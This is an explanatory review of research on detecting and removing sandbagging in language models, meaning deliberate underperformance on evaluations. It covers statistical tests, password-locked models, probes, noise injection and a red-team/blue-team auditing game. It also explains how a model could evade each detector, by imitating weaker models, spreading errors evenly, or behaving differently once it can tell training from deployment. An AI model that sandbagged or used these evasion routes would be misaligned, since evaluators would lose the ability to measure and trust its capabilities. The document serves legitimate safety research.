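People who claim to have lost their memory after an accident may be eligible for compensation, so psychologists needed ways to tell real memory loss from pretence long before language models existed. In one such method, the forced-choice test, the examiner might show a five-digit number, wait a few seconds, then show it again next to a different number and ask which one the patient had seen. Patients who can't remember have to guess, so they should get about half the answers right.

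People who are pretending often choose the wrong number on purpose, but they can only do this reliably if they recognise the right one. Over 25 questions, guessing gives 12 or 13 right answers on average. The probability of getting 5 or fewer is

(1 + 25 + 300 + 2,300 + 12,650 + 53,130) / 2²⁵ = 68,406 / 33,554,432 = 0.002

The numbers in brackets count the ways of getting none right, one right, and so on up to five. A score this low is strong evidence that the person knew the answers.

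*Effectiveness of the forced‐choice coin test for detecting malingering* (Tsuji, 2023) describes a theft suspect who claimed to have an intellectual disability. Tsuji repeatedly showed the suspect two small sets of coins and asked which was worth more. The suspect chose the wrong set every time, in more than ten trials. Someone guessing would get ten in a row wrong about one time in 1,000.

This reasoning assumes that people who don't know the answer guess at random. If the less valuable set always had more coins in it, a person who really couldn't add up money might choose it every time. Language models can go wrong in the same way on questions with a tempting wrong answer, such as the one about how much dirt is in a hole. A model that gives the tempting answer every time because it doesn't know the right one scores close to zero, far below chance.

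### Few people who feign score that low

The bigger problem is that many people who feign don't score low enough to be caught. *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) reports that in laboratory studies, forced-choice tests catch 40 to 60 per cent of volunteers told to feign. About 40 per cent of these volunteers report choosing wrong answers on purpose. Another 45 to 50 per cent guess how the test works and mix right and wrong answers, so they score about as well as someone answering at random.

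Below-chance scores can be rarer still among real patients. In *From "below chance" to "a single error is one too many"*, Erdodi (2023) studied 470 patients who took two forced-choice memory tests. None scored below chance, although some had failed several other tests of whether they were trying. The memory tests are so easy that all 40 patients with dementia scored above chance, and more than 95 per cent of the patients who passed the other tests made no mistakes. Erdodi therefore treats even one error as a warning sign. Testers of language models could do the same by including questions that every comparable model gets right.

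How difficult a test seems also affects how often people score below chance. Greve, Binder and Bianchini (2009), in *Rates of below-chance performance in forced-choice symptom validity tests*, compared results from 1,032 people with alleged injuries or pain and found more below-chance scores on sections that seemed difficult than on sections that seemed easy. Coaching can make deliberate errors harder to detect. In *The effect of coaching on the simulated malingering of memory impairment*, volunteers who had been told about the tests as well as the symptoms were the hardest to catch. A large language model has probably had this kind of coaching, since published papers describe the tests.

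People who try to mix right and wrong answers randomly leave a different trace. They switch between the two too often, about 60 per cent of the time instead of 50. In a test of 25 questions, that means about 14 switches instead of 12, which could easily be luck. In 100 questions, it means 59 instead of 50. Orthey and colleagues had volunteers feign red-green blindness in a 100-question test and compared them with simulated guessers. Given one feigner and one guesser picked at random, the number of switches would identify the feigner 69 per cent of the time. A program that uses a random number generator would not switch too often in this way.

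### Small models told to do badly

Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, tested whether language models score below chance when told to underperform. Cacioli preregistered the study, publishing the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting any data. Three small models answered 500 questions in each of four subjects (physics, law, psychology and economics) under four kinds of instruction, for a total of 24,000 answers. Each question had ten options, so guessing would score 10 per cent on average.

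In one of the instructions, Cacioli told the models to underperform deliberately, as if they were much weaker, and predicted that at least 3 of the 12 combinations of model and subject would then score significantly below chance. After a correction for running 12 tests, a combination had to get about 29 or fewer answers right out of 500 to meet that standard. None came close, as the lowest score was 78 right answers, or 15.6 per cent.

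The table gives each model's average score across the four subjects. The last three instructions were variants of a single condition, so each applied to only about a third of the questions.

| Instruction | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer normally | 45.4% | 40.2% | 42.0% |
| Underperform deliberately | 43.5% | 26.0% | 39.5% |
| Answer as a struggling student | 44.2% | 38.6% | 44.0% |
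| Disagree with the consensus answer | 38.2% | 16.5% | 34.1% |
| Pick the least likely answer | 5.7% | 21.2% | 5.0% |

Qwen and Phi mostly ignored the instruction to underperform, and gave the same letter as before on 61 to 89 per cent of the questions, depending on the subject. But when they had to pick the least likely answer, Qwen's score fell as low as 2.4 per cent in economics and Phi's to 3.0 per cent in two subjects. Both models can therefore recognise many right answers well enough to avoid them. In law, however, Qwen scored 12.0 per cent and Phi 8.4 per cent, which is too close to the 10 per cent expected from guessing to mean much with about 167 questions.

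The result depended on the wording of the instruction. A model can follow "Pick the least likely answer" as a procedure for each question. It can satisfy "deliberately underperform" in many ways, most of which don't involve finding the right answer first. Llama obeyed the instruction to underperform, but its score didn't fall below chance under any of the instructions.

These results apply to small models that had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning. Larger models can score below chance, as Claude Opus 5 did when Gan and colleagues asked it for a fifth of its normal accuracy. But it was also following an instruction, and a model trying to hide its ability would have no reason to do worse than guessing.

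### Crowding the answers onto a few letters

When Llama answered normally, it chose E and F each between 10 and 11 per cent of the time, about as often as expected with ten options. When told to underperform, it chose E for 31.8 per cent of the questions and F for 26.1 per cent. The instruction raised its accuracy by 32.7 percentage points on physics questions whose right answer was E, and lowered it by 22.7 points on those whose right answer was A.

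A single number can summarise this crowding. If pᵢ is the share of answers that go to letter i, the normalised entropy is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p₁₀ log p₁₀) / log 10

The score for how evenly a model spreads its answers is 1 if the model uses all ten letters equally often and 0 if it always gives the same one. Llama's score fell from 0.977 to 0.793.

Each question's options had appeared in a fixed order, so the wrong answers at E and F might have been more attractive than the others. In a preregistered follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, Cacioli asked the same 2,000 questions twice, once in the original order and once with the options rotated. A rotation by three places, for example, moves the option at A to D and the one at H to A. If the model had been choosing options for their content, its answers would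 have moved with them.

Overall, the positions chosen stayed about the same after the options were rotated. Llama chose E for 51.2 per cent of the questions in the original order and 49.9 per cent after the rotation. It was right 72.1 per cent of the time when the correct answer was at E, but only 4.3 per cent when it was at A.

The preregistered test was stricter, and its result was ambiguous. Cacioli would conclude that the model was following positions only if it gave the same letter before and after the rotation on more than half of the questions. It did so on 37.3 per cent. On another 19.7 per cent its answer moved with the content, and on the rest it did neither. Cacioli thinks the threshold was badly chosen, which is plausible because a model drawing letters at random, with the same frequencies, would have given the same letter both times on only about 31 per cent of the questions.

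The model's answers did depend to some extent on the questions, though. The right answer was at E in about a tenth of them. Since the model chose E half of the time overall and 72 per cent of the time when it was right, it must have chosen E about 47 per cent of the time when it was wrong. The model was therefore more likely to choose E when E was right, whereas deliberately avoiding right answers would have made it less likely to.

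Counting letters takes little compute and needs no access to the model's internals, but it isn't ready for use as a detector. Only one of the three models behaved this way, and nobody has measured how often the test would wrongly flag a model that was answering normally. Models are known to favour certain positions when they are unsure of an answer, and Phi chose J 18.8 per cent of the time even when it was answering normally. The effect also varies for no obvious reason. Llama chose E 31.8 per cent of the time in the first study and 51.2 per cent in the second, on the same questions in the same order. A more capable model could avoid detection by spreading its wrong answers evenly over the letters.

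### Failing the wrong questions

A score that stays above chance can still be suspicious if too many of the mistakes are on easy questions. Orthey and colleagues describe a study in which people feigning a mental deficit took a test of 100 puzzles, from very easy to nearly impossible. Honest people's scores fall towards chance as the puzzles get harder, but the feigners' scores were below chance on the easy puzzles and rose towards it on the hard ones.

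The same approach works for language models, because two models with the same average can fail different questions. Here are some invented figures for a test with equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions:

| | Easy | Medium | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model, answering normally | 95% | 70% | 30% | 65% |
| Truly weaker model | 70% | 30% | 5% | 35% |
| Strong model, spoiling answers at random | 51% | 38% | 16% | 35% |

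To lower its average from 65 to 35 per cent, the strong model has to keep 35/65, or 54 per cent, of its right answers. If it chooses at random which ones to spoil, it keeps 54 per cent of them at every level of difficulty. It then gets far more easy questions wrong than the weaker model does, and three times as many hard ones right.

With only 20 questions at each level, the weaker model would get about 14 easy ones and 1 hard one right, and the spoiler about 10 and 3. Neither difference is conclusive alone. Psychologists combine them in a person-fit statistic, which measures how well a whole set of answers matches the estimated ability of whoever gave them. If Pⱼ is the probability that someone of that ability gets question j right, a right answer adds ln Pⱼ to a total and a wrong one adds ln(1 − Pⱼ). Missing an easy question that the weaker model gets right 70 per cent of the time adds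 −1.20, while getting it right adds −0.36. Solving a hard question adds −3.00, and missing it adds only −0.05. The total, l, is then compared with what one would expect:

l_z = (l − expected l) / standard deviation of l

An honest model's l_z should be around 0. On the 60 questions in this example, its total would average −28.4 with a standard deviation of 3.8. The spoiler's total would average −39.5, so its l_z would be about −2.9, which is low enough to attract attention.

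Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tried this on real models, although their test measured refusal of harmful requests rather than ability. They used the answers of 171 models to estimate how hard each of 196 requests was, counting a request as harder if fewer models refused it. They then told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, which made the models look safer than they were. They set the threshold so that 10 per cent of the ordinary models failed.

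The statistic flagged 90 per cent of the runs in which the extra caution applied only to a model's weakest category of request, and 97 per cent of those in which it applied only to requests with a trigger phrase. It flagged only 35 per cent of the runs in which the model was cautious about everything, because such a model gives the same pattern of answers as a naturally strict one. To catch these runs, a tester needs an earlier estimate of the same model's behaviour. Comparing that with the current estimate caught 84 per cent of them, and the two methods together caught at least 94 per cent of the runs of every kind.

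A false-positive rate of 10 per cent is high if few models underperform deliberately. Suppose that 10 models out of 1,000 underperform selectively when tested. The person-fit statistic would flag 9 or 10 of them, but also 99 of the other 990. Models can also have odd patterns of answers for harmless reasons, such as training concentrated on one subject.

The approach also fails if a model copies a weaker model's pattern of errors as well as its score. A model that reproduced a weaker one's answers, as Maia reproduces the moves of weaker chess players, would score 70, 30 and 5 per cent in the example, and its l_z would be close to 0. How hard this is depends on the method. *AI Sandbagging* reports only mediocre success in training a model to give the answers that a weaker model would, and the small model that Gan and colleagues trained still failed too many easy questions. But Cacioli's follow-up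 reports that in the auditing games run by Taylor and colleagues, where one team trained models to sandbag and another tried to identify them, detection methods based on accuracy failed because the models imitated weaker ones so well.

### Asking the same question in other words

A single set of answers can't show whether a model would give the same answers again. Repeating the questions exposes noise that is generated afresh each time, but not repeatable noise like GNU Backgammon's, which is the same whenever a position recurs. Rewording a question is the closest equivalent to presenting the same position in a form that the program treats as new.

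In *Same Question, Different Lies*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues (2026) base a method called C³ (cross-context consistency) on this idea. They compare a model that sandbags to an employee who does poor work to avoid being given more. Someone who can't do a task makes mistakes in the same places every time, but someone who is pretending has to decide each time where to hold back, and won't always decide the same way.

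To apply C³, a tester asks each question in several wordings and converts every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the answer's meaning. The distance between two embeddings u and v is 1 − (u · v)/(|u||v|), which is 0 when they point in the same direction. The tester averages these distances and treats a high average as a sign of sandbagging. The method needs no examples of sandbagging to learn from.

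In a companion paper, *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, the same researchers report that this kind of check caught 67 per cent of sandbagging at a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, and they say the problem remains open. The paper is more useful as a warning about a rival method, a classifier that learns to separate the embeddings of honest and deceptive answers. The classifier caught 89 per cent of deceptive answers when they came from different models than the honest ones, but only 2 per cent when both came from the same model, because it had learned to recognise which model was writing. Another method, in which a trusted model rates how suspicious each answer looks, tended to rate wrong answers as suspicious whether or not the errors were deliberate.

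C³ depends on honest mistakes being consistent, and often they aren't. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (Wu, Jiang and Aragam, 2026) describes a different method, also called C3, which puts an irrelevant sentence before each question and measures how much the answers change. For example, a sum about visitors to Buckingham Palace might follow a remark about tourists visiting a castle. Across 16 models and six sets of questions, none of which involved sandbagging, wrong answers tended to change more than right ones. A right answer was more stable than a wrong one in about 92 per cent of pairs on simple arithmetic stories, but in only 60 per cent on high-school statistics.

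An example shows why the kind of ignorance matters. Suppose a question has four options. A model with a firm misconception picks the same wrong option every time, so its answers to two wordings always agree. A model that has no idea picks at random, and its answers agree 25 per cent of the time. Now take a model that knows the answer, gives it half of the time and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random. Its answers agree with probability

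0.5² + 3 × (0.5/3)² = 0.33

The sandbagging model is less consistent than the one with a misconception but more consistent than the one that guesses. Inconsistent answers are therefore weak evidence of sandbagging unless the tester also knows how consistent an honest model with the same score would be. A sandbagging model could also make its errors consistent by picking topics to fail on and keeping to them, however the questions are worded.

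### Bad moves with good arguments

In chess, a tester can measure exactly how bad each move was. Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters*, had four copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro play as a team against Stockfish set to a rating of 2,200. On each turn, Stockfish supplied four candidate moves of different quality, and the players analysed them, argued and voted.

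In some games, one player was an imposter. It first analysed its move honestly in private, then published a false analysis and argued for a poor move. It avoided the worst move, which would have been hard to defend. In other games, an honest but weak player took the imposter's place, so the researchers could compare deliberate errors with unintended ones.

With four honest players, the team finished the median game 198 centipawns ahead. With the weak player it finished 91 ahead, and with an early version of the imposter it finished 116 behind. The imposter thus lowered the team's median result by 314 centipawns and the weak player by 107. This difference doesn't make deliberate errors easy to recognise by their size, because the imposter did more damage by persuading the others, and an equally persuasive weak player could have done as much harm. The comparison also rests on only 20 games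 of each kind.

Recognising the imposter was hard even with its arguments available. When the researchers gave Gemini 3.1 Pro complete discussions and asked it to name the imposter in each, it missed 61 per cent of the imposters. It tended to classify players as honest if they sounded sincere and argued for a plausible move. Warning the players that there might be an imposter helped when there was one, but when there was none, the team's median lead fell from 198 to 46.5 centipawns. If the team included a weak but honest player, the others accused that player.

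A simple detector based on pairs of neighbouring words at first had an F1 score of 0.99. (F1 combines the share of imposters that a detector catches with the share of its accusations that are correct, and 1 is perfect.) The researchers then let the imposter's strategy evolve to avoid detection, and the score fell to 0.02. The detector had relied on phrases that the imposter could change without playing any better. A small language model trained for the task did best. It flagged the evolved imposters in only 34 per cent of their turns, but when it could expel a player for the rest of the game, it removed the imposter in 89 per cent of the games.

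These detectors read what the players wrote, so they had far more to go on than a list of moves. *Propensities Please* also looks beyond the answers when it counts deliberate errors in its data-analysis test. It only uses questions that the same model got right when nothing depended on the score, which shows that the model could have done better. If the model then gets one wrong, a second model reads the whole transcript, including the reasoning, and the error counts only if the second model judges it deliberate.

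### The traces that each method leaves

A tester who has only the answers can look for the following traces. Added error takes up three rows of the table because a program can choose its wrong answers in several ways.

| Method of weakening | Trace in the answers | Test | How the test fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource limit | Easy questions stay right, and those that need more steps fail | Sort the mistakes by the number of steps a question needs | A program that has reached its real limit leaves the same trace |
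| Added error: spoiling answers at random | Too many easy questions wrong and too many hard ones right, with answers that change between attempts | Person-fit statistic, repetition and rewording | Honest guessing also varies, and repeatable errors don't |
| Added error: avoiding the right answer | A score below chance | Probability of so low a score by guessing | The program can stop at chance, and tempting wrong answers can push an honest score below it |
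| Added error: favouring certain options | Answers crowded onto a few letters | Count the letters, then rotate the options | Unsure models also favour certain letters, and a program can spread its errors evenly |
| Imitation | Mistakes typical of a weaker performer, sometimes with too few blunders or too much success on hard questions | Compare the answers, question by question, with those of real weaker performers | A good imitator matches them |

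## Testing whether a missing ability is still there

When a good imitator's answers reveal nothing, a tester may still learn something by examining the program's internal states and weights. In November 2026, Jiao and colleagues used this approach to find out why Maia-2, the network that predicts the moves of chess players at a chosen rating, plays badly at low ratings. The network might fail to detect an attack on its knight, or it might detect the attack and still choose a move that doesn't address it.

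They collected about 1.15 million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at its lowest rating but always plays the best move from some higher rating upward. Only the rating differs, so it must explain the change.

### Reading chess concepts from the network

As Maia-2 processes a position, it produces an internal state that can be summarised as a list of 1,024 numbers. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to answer one yes-or-no question, such as whether a piece on f3 has more attackers than defenders. Jiao and colleagues trained probes for 172 such concepts, including forks, pins and threats on every square. About half the positions in each test contained the concept, so guessing would have been right about half the time.

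The probes were right about 96 per cent of the time at every rating. For a typical concept, accuracy varied by about half a percentage point between ratings. Probes trained at the highest rating were still right about 93 per cent of the time at the lowest, so the network stores the information in much the same form at both ratings.

Maia-2's design makes this result less surprising. The early layers extract features from the board before the rating has any influence, and much of this information could pass through to the end. A probe also shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it to choose a move. Testing whether the network uses it requires changing something and seeing whether the moves improve.

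### Getting the better move back

Maia-2's last layer converts the 1,024 numbers into a score for each possible move. Jiao and colleagues retrained only this layer, which holds 8.2 per cent of the network's parameters. They trained a separate copy for each of the 71 concepts with enough suitable positions. They trained each copy to choose the best moves, which Maia-2 already chose at its highest rating.

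They also tried steering, which needs no retraining of Maia-2. A second network split part of Maia-2's internal state into 16,384 features, few of them active at once. The researchers made the features most closely associated with a concept 2 to 20 times as strong, then let Maia-2 finish choosing its move. As a control, they did the same with randomly chosen features.

| Change to Maia-2 | Best move chosen, ratings below 1,200 | Best move chosen, ratings 1,800–1,999 |
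|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4% | 89.4% |
| Random features strengthened | 16.3% | 89.4% |
| Concept features strengthened | 42.7% | 90.7% |
| Last layer retrained | 82.8% | 91.2% |

Random steering hardly improved the network's play, so disturbing the network is not enough. Steering with the right features improved it a lot, although the network still missed most of the best moves at the lowest ratings.

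The retraining result is harder to interpret, because training on correct answers can teach an ability as well as reveal one. Two controls partly address this problem. In the first, the researchers trained the last layer only on internal states from the highest rating. It still found the best move 80.0 per cent of the time at the lowest ratings, so it had not needed to learn a special correction for low-rated play. In the second, a layer trained on one concept did worse than the original on positions about other concepts, except in the lowest band, so retraining had not simply produced a better chess player.

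However, the second control does not rule out a learned habit. In every training position for a given concept, the best move dealt with that concept, so a layer trained on threats to f3 could do well by learning to save whatever is on f3. That would also explain why it did badly elsewhere. The information about the threat must have been in the network already, because the last layer can only reweight what it receives, but some of the tendency to act on it may have come from the training. Steering is less open to this objection, although the researchers chose its strength using positions with known answers. The experiments show that low-rated Maia-2 retains information that supports better moves, but not how much of the rise to 82.8 per cent is recovered skill.

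### Models locked with a password

Anyone can see how well Maia-2 can play by raising its rating setting. A language model that sandbags has no such setting, so researchers test their methods for finding hidden abilities on models in which they have hidden an ability themselves.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to do well only when the prompt contained a password. In the training data, problems with the password had good answers, and problems without it had answers from a much weaker model. For instance, a model with 7 billion parameters learned to write code like one with 1 billion unless the prompt contained the password. The score with the password shows how much ability there is to recover.

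The researchers tried to recover the hidden ability without the password by fine-tuning, or training the model further on a fairly small set of examples. For tasks that needed a long answer, such as programming and mathematics, a single good demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance. A multiple-choice exam took a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because a full written solution contains more information than the letter of a multiple-choice answer and is harder to memorise.

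Unlocking one subject often unlocked others, even when each had its own password. But training on a subject that had never been locked did little to unlock the locked ones. When the demonstrations came from a weak model, the locked model ended up better than the weak model but often far below its own full performance.

The number of demonstrations used in training helps show whether the training revealed an ability or taught it. Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model possesses an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, and a prompt is not reasonable if it supplies the ability itself. For example, a prompt can ask a model to translate like a professional but can't include a French–English dictionary. Similarly, training on one worked solution can't teach a model to program, so a large improvement afterward must come mostly from what the model could already do. This argument is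 much weaker after training on thousands of solutions.

### When there are no good demonstrations

A tester who can recognise a good answer but not write one can use reinforcement learning, which has the model attempt problems and trains it on the attempts that succeed. In one version, Greenblatt and colleagues had the model produce 640 answers per round and trained it on the best 64. If 10 per cent of the answers are right, all 64 can be correct, but if only 1 per cent are right, about 58 of the 64 will be wrong. The method often worked, but it did poorly in mathematics when the locked model was imitating one that hardly ever solved a problem.

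A model that sandbagged for reasons of its own could cause the same failure by never giving a good answer during training. Researchers call this exploration hacking. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (Ryd and colleagues, 2026) tested a remedy on mathematics, graduate-level science and competitive programming. The model first learns from a weaker model's demonstrations, which get it to start trying correct answers that reinforcement learning can then reward. According to The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb*, this recovered 88 to 99 per cent of full performance even when the weaker model was Llama-8B.

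Neither step was reliable alone. The abstract on the website of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, says reinforcement learning without demonstrations almost always led the model to exploit the grading instead of improving. It also says the combined method depends on the model not being able to tell training from real use. A model that can tell the difference may perform well in training and go back to sandbagging afterwards.

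*Propensities Please* describes a way to change what a model expects instead. The researchers fine-tuned models on invented documents, written as if a particular notice that monitoring was off could be trusted. In a simple test, they told a model to conceal its pursuit of sales. When the prompt contained the notice, the model withheld damaging information from a customer in 11 per cent of conversations before this training and in 90 per cent afterwards. Such documents need not contain answers to any test questions, so if a model scored higher after training on them, it probably wouldn't be because it had learned the subject. However, the method gives only a lower bound on what a model is hiding, so finding no change doesn't show that it is hiding nothing.

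### How strong the locks are

Fine-tuning tends to make shallow changes that more fine-tuning can undo, so a lock installed this way may be unusually easy to break. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this on very small models that applied sequences of simple functions to numbers. Models that had learned the lock from the start needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked afterwards, but still only a small number.

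*The Elicitation Game* introduced a more resistant lock based on circuit breaking, a training method that pushes a model's internal states away from their original values. Steering failed to recover the locked ability, but fine-tuning still could.

A recovered score can also give a false impression of what the training did. *An empirical study of methods for SFTing opaque reasoning* reports methods that restored the performance of models whose system prompts told them to underperform. The training had damaged the models' general ability to follow system prompts, without making them averse to sandbagging. There is no reason to expect such damage to restore the performance of a model whose sandbagging doesn't depend on its system prompt.

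### Adding random noise

In noise injection, the tester adds small random amounts to the model's weights, runs the test again, and repeats this with larger amounts. The method needs neither a password nor a good demonstration. A model performing at its full ability should get worse, or at least not much better, because random changes are very unlikely to improve a trained network. If a model is suppressing its ability, the noise may disrupt the suppression before it does much damage to the ability itself, in which case the score will rise.

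Tice and colleagues, who proposed this test in 2024, found such rises in models that someone had prompted or trained to sandbag. They measured the effect with an improvement ratio:

ξ = best accuracy at any noise level / accuracy without noise

Taylor and colleagues later tried a version of the method. For models prompted to sandbag, the ratio was typically about 2. For two password-locked models, it averaged only 1.09 on tasks where they sandbagged and 1.04 on tasks where they performed well. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.018), but the values varied a lot. If they are roughly normally distributed with the reported spreads, a sandbagged task would have a higher ratio than a task done well only about two times in three.

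The ratio is also biased upwards, because it uses the best of several results. Suppose an honest model gets 50 per cent right on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points between runs. Even if none of ten noise levels affects its ability, the best of the ten scores will average about 58 per cent, a ratio of 1.15. A tester can reduce this bias by choosing the noise level on one set of questions and measuring the improvement on another, or by running more questions, but both take more computing time.

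Fabien Roger's *Fuzzing LLMs sometimes makes them reveal their secrets* reports tests that added noise to a model's internal states instead of its weights. The noise clearly helped when a prompt told the model to answer sums like a toddler who always makes mistakes and the model had to answer without reasoning first. In a test of a password-locked mathematics model on 32 problems, noise gave no improvement when the model always chose its most likely next word. When the model chose its words at random, even the best of 100 noise patterns gave only a small improvement. Another method searches for useful changes instead of drawing them at random, and its developer reported in a comment on the post that it had raised a locked model's mathematics score from 3 to 23 per cent.

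Noise therefore seems to work much better against an instruction to fail than against a trained habit of failing.

### Probes for deception

The chess probes looked for knowledge of the subject, but a tester can also train a probe to detect dishonesty. In one method, the tester tells the model to pretend to be either an honest or a dishonest character, then shows it a true or false statement. The probe learns to distinguish the internal states that the two instructions produce. The tester then applies the probe while the model takes a test, hoping that deliberate wrong answers produce states like those of the dishonest character.

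*White box control at UK AISI update on sandbagging*, a 2025 post from the UK's AI Security Institute, first describes tests on small models instructed to underperform on simple tasks. Probes, which read a model's internal activity, did consistently well at detecting these models. Other models that read the reasoning for signs of sandbagging did worse as the tasks became harder. Later experiments gave less positive results for looking inside models, and simple methods left much room for improvement. The researchers also looked at recent test runs of frontier models and found no overt signs of sandbagging.

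Probes trained on one model may not work on another. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites work showing that their performance varies between models and that they generalise poorly across types of deception.

### Resetting a single signal

A probe reads the internal state without changing the answer. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, changed the state to see whether the right answer came back. They recorded a model's internal states on 40 questions when it answered honestly and when it was sandbagging. Subtracting one average from the other gives a direction, v, along which the two conditions differ. While the model is sandbagging, the researchers then replace its internal state h at one layer with

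h + (t − h · v)v

where t is the average honest position along that direction. This changes how far the state lies along v and leaves everything else about it alone.

The change has to come late enough that later layers don't restore the sandbagging signal, but before the model has settled on an answer. Tan and colleagues measured success as the share of the lost accuracy that returned. For example, if a model scores 90 per cent honestly, 20 per cent when sandbagging and 87 per cent after the change, the recovery is (87 − 20)/(90 − 20), or 96 per cent. The median recovery was also 96 per cent in 33 runs with models that sandbagged because of a prompt, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The method restored the ability in 28 of the 33.

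This is better evidence than fine-tuning that the model already had the ability. The weights don't change, and the researchers use the same direction and target value for every question, so the edit can hardly contain the answers to a science test.

But it failed at every layer on circuit-broken models, where many layers change the whole internal state. Restoring the full ability in those models required inserting the internal data that the password would have produced. Both methods need a condition in which the model answers honestly, so an evaluator who suspects sandbagging but doesn't know what switches it off can't calculate the direction or record the password's effect.

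### A blind test of the detectors

In most of these experiments, the researchers knew which models were sandbagging. In December 2025, Taylor and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic reported an auditing game in which the people doing the detecting weren't told. A red team of three or four people built five models, and a blue team of about the same size had to work out which were sandbagging and on which tasks.

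The blue team had the models' weights and test transcripts. For comparison, they could also use Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a weaker model they knew to be honest. They were not allowed to compare the five models with one another or try to identify the original models behind them. In the first phase, they had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and use probes. In the second, they had another 80 person-hours and could train the models on up to 16 demonstrations from a stronger model.

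To win, the blue team had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90 per cent to every sandbagging model and at most 50 per cent to every honest one, and give clear evidence for each accusation. The red team could give models odd habits to cause false alarms, but an honest model could not score more than five percentage points below the original on any task in the game.

| Model | What it really was | Blue team's probability of sandbagging, phase 1 | Phase 2 |
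|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tasks by imitating Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging only on hacking challenges, and overusing double negatives | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, but overusing double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, but sometimes switching languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | An honest copy of Llama-3.1-8B with extra layers that did nothing | 95% | 95% |

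The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Tossing a coin for each model would get two or three right on average. After the first phase, the team wrote that Cedar was the only model that should be deployed. They probably exaggerated some of their probabilities because the rules rewarded confidence, but their wrong classifications were genuine mistakes.

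They had done much better in a practice game with simpler models, catching one of the two sandbagging models and accusing none of the honest ones. Detectors are usually tested on fixed examples of sandbagging. *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (2026) raises the problem that a detector that passes such a test may miss a model adapted to evade it.

### Which methods helped the auditors

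Most of the wrong accusations in the first phase came from trying different prompts. The blue team expected these to help a sandbagging model more than an honest one, so they tried worked examples and sixteen system prompts, some irrelevant, such as Bible verses. Honest models often improved just as much. Yew looked suspicious partly because the team expected it to do better than the reference model, since it was bigger, but it was the same model with padding added.

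The deception probes pointed to the right answer for Cedar. Their readings were high across many tasks, and the researchers later confirmed that they fell when Cedar received its password. But the blue team didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them. Double negatives raised the readings in Baobab and Oak, as the red team had hoped. Maple's readings looked high only because the blue team had compared them with a small set of ordinary conversations, and the difference disappeared with a larger, more varied set. In Oak, the probes could not distinguish sandbagging from honest answers.

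UK AISI's website describes methods that look inside the model as significantly more promising than those that don't. That is a fair description for Cedar, but the blue team could not have known which probe readings to believe.

Training on a single correct demonstration was the most useful method. It brought out Cedar's full ability, and the blue team changed their verdict. The team ran out of time to train Oak on the hacking challenges, the only task where it was sandbagging. When the researchers did this training afterwards, Oak's score rose by about 35 points.

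Oak's password raised its score by only 13 points, though. The demonstration therefore recovered the hidden ability and added about 22 more points, either by teaching Oak about the task or by bringing out performance that the password had not. An evaluator who attributed the whole rise to sandbagging would have overestimated the sandbagging by a factor of nearly three.

Honest models also improved. Baobab gained 10 points on a hard science test, so the blue team kept accusing it. The reference model gained 10 points on a set of reasoning problems. The improvement was clearest in noughts and crosses, where most of the models reached nearly 100 per cent after one demonstration. The opponent always played the same way, so a model could repeat the moves it had just seen. The blue team also trained on each demonstration many times and kept the version with the highest score. Keeping the highest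 score would exaggerate an honest model's improvement for the same reason as taking the best of several noise levels.

Training on one task and testing on another helped with Cedar but not with Oak. After training on a demonstration from the science test, Cedar gained 17 points on the hacking challenges and 41 at noughts and crosses. Oak had learned to fail on only one kind of task, and training on other tasks didn't restore its performance. The reference model also improved on tasks it had not trained on, so even this kind of transfer is not a reliable sign of sandbagging. Training the models to stop refusing requests didn't restore either sandbagging model's performance and made results worse on most tasks.

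After the game, the researchers searched Cedar and Oak for suspicious features, using the same kind of network that split up Maia-2's internal states. Features related to errors and hedging turned up more often in these two models than in the original Llama model. But the original model's most active feature during the tests was related to refusing unethical requests, although it had refused nothing. An auditor might easily have mistaken that for a sign of sandbagging.

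One game with five models can't establish how often any of these methods succeeds, but it does show that removing sandbagging can be easier than detecting it. Removal only requires that no model is left underperforming, while detection also requires not accusing honest models.

### Access and order

An evaluator's choice of test depends first on how much access the developer allows. An evaluator who can only send prompts is limited to the first row of this table.

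| Test | Access needed | Sign of a retained ability | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | Sending prompts and reading answers | The score rises | Honest models improve too |
| Deception probe | Reading internal states, plus examples of honest and dishonest text | High readings on the test but not in ordinary conversation | Odd phrasing sets it off |
| Noise injection | Changing the weights, and many repeated runs | The score rises instead of falling | Weak against trained sandbagging |
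| Resetting one signal | Reading and changing internal states, plus a condition with honest answers | The score returns without training | The evaluator rarely has such a condition |
| One demonstration | Training the model, plus one good answer per task | A much larger rise than in a comparable honest model | It can also teach the task |
| Demonstrations, then reinforcement learning | Training the model, plus a way to grade answers | Performance far above the demonstrations | More training makes teaching more likely |

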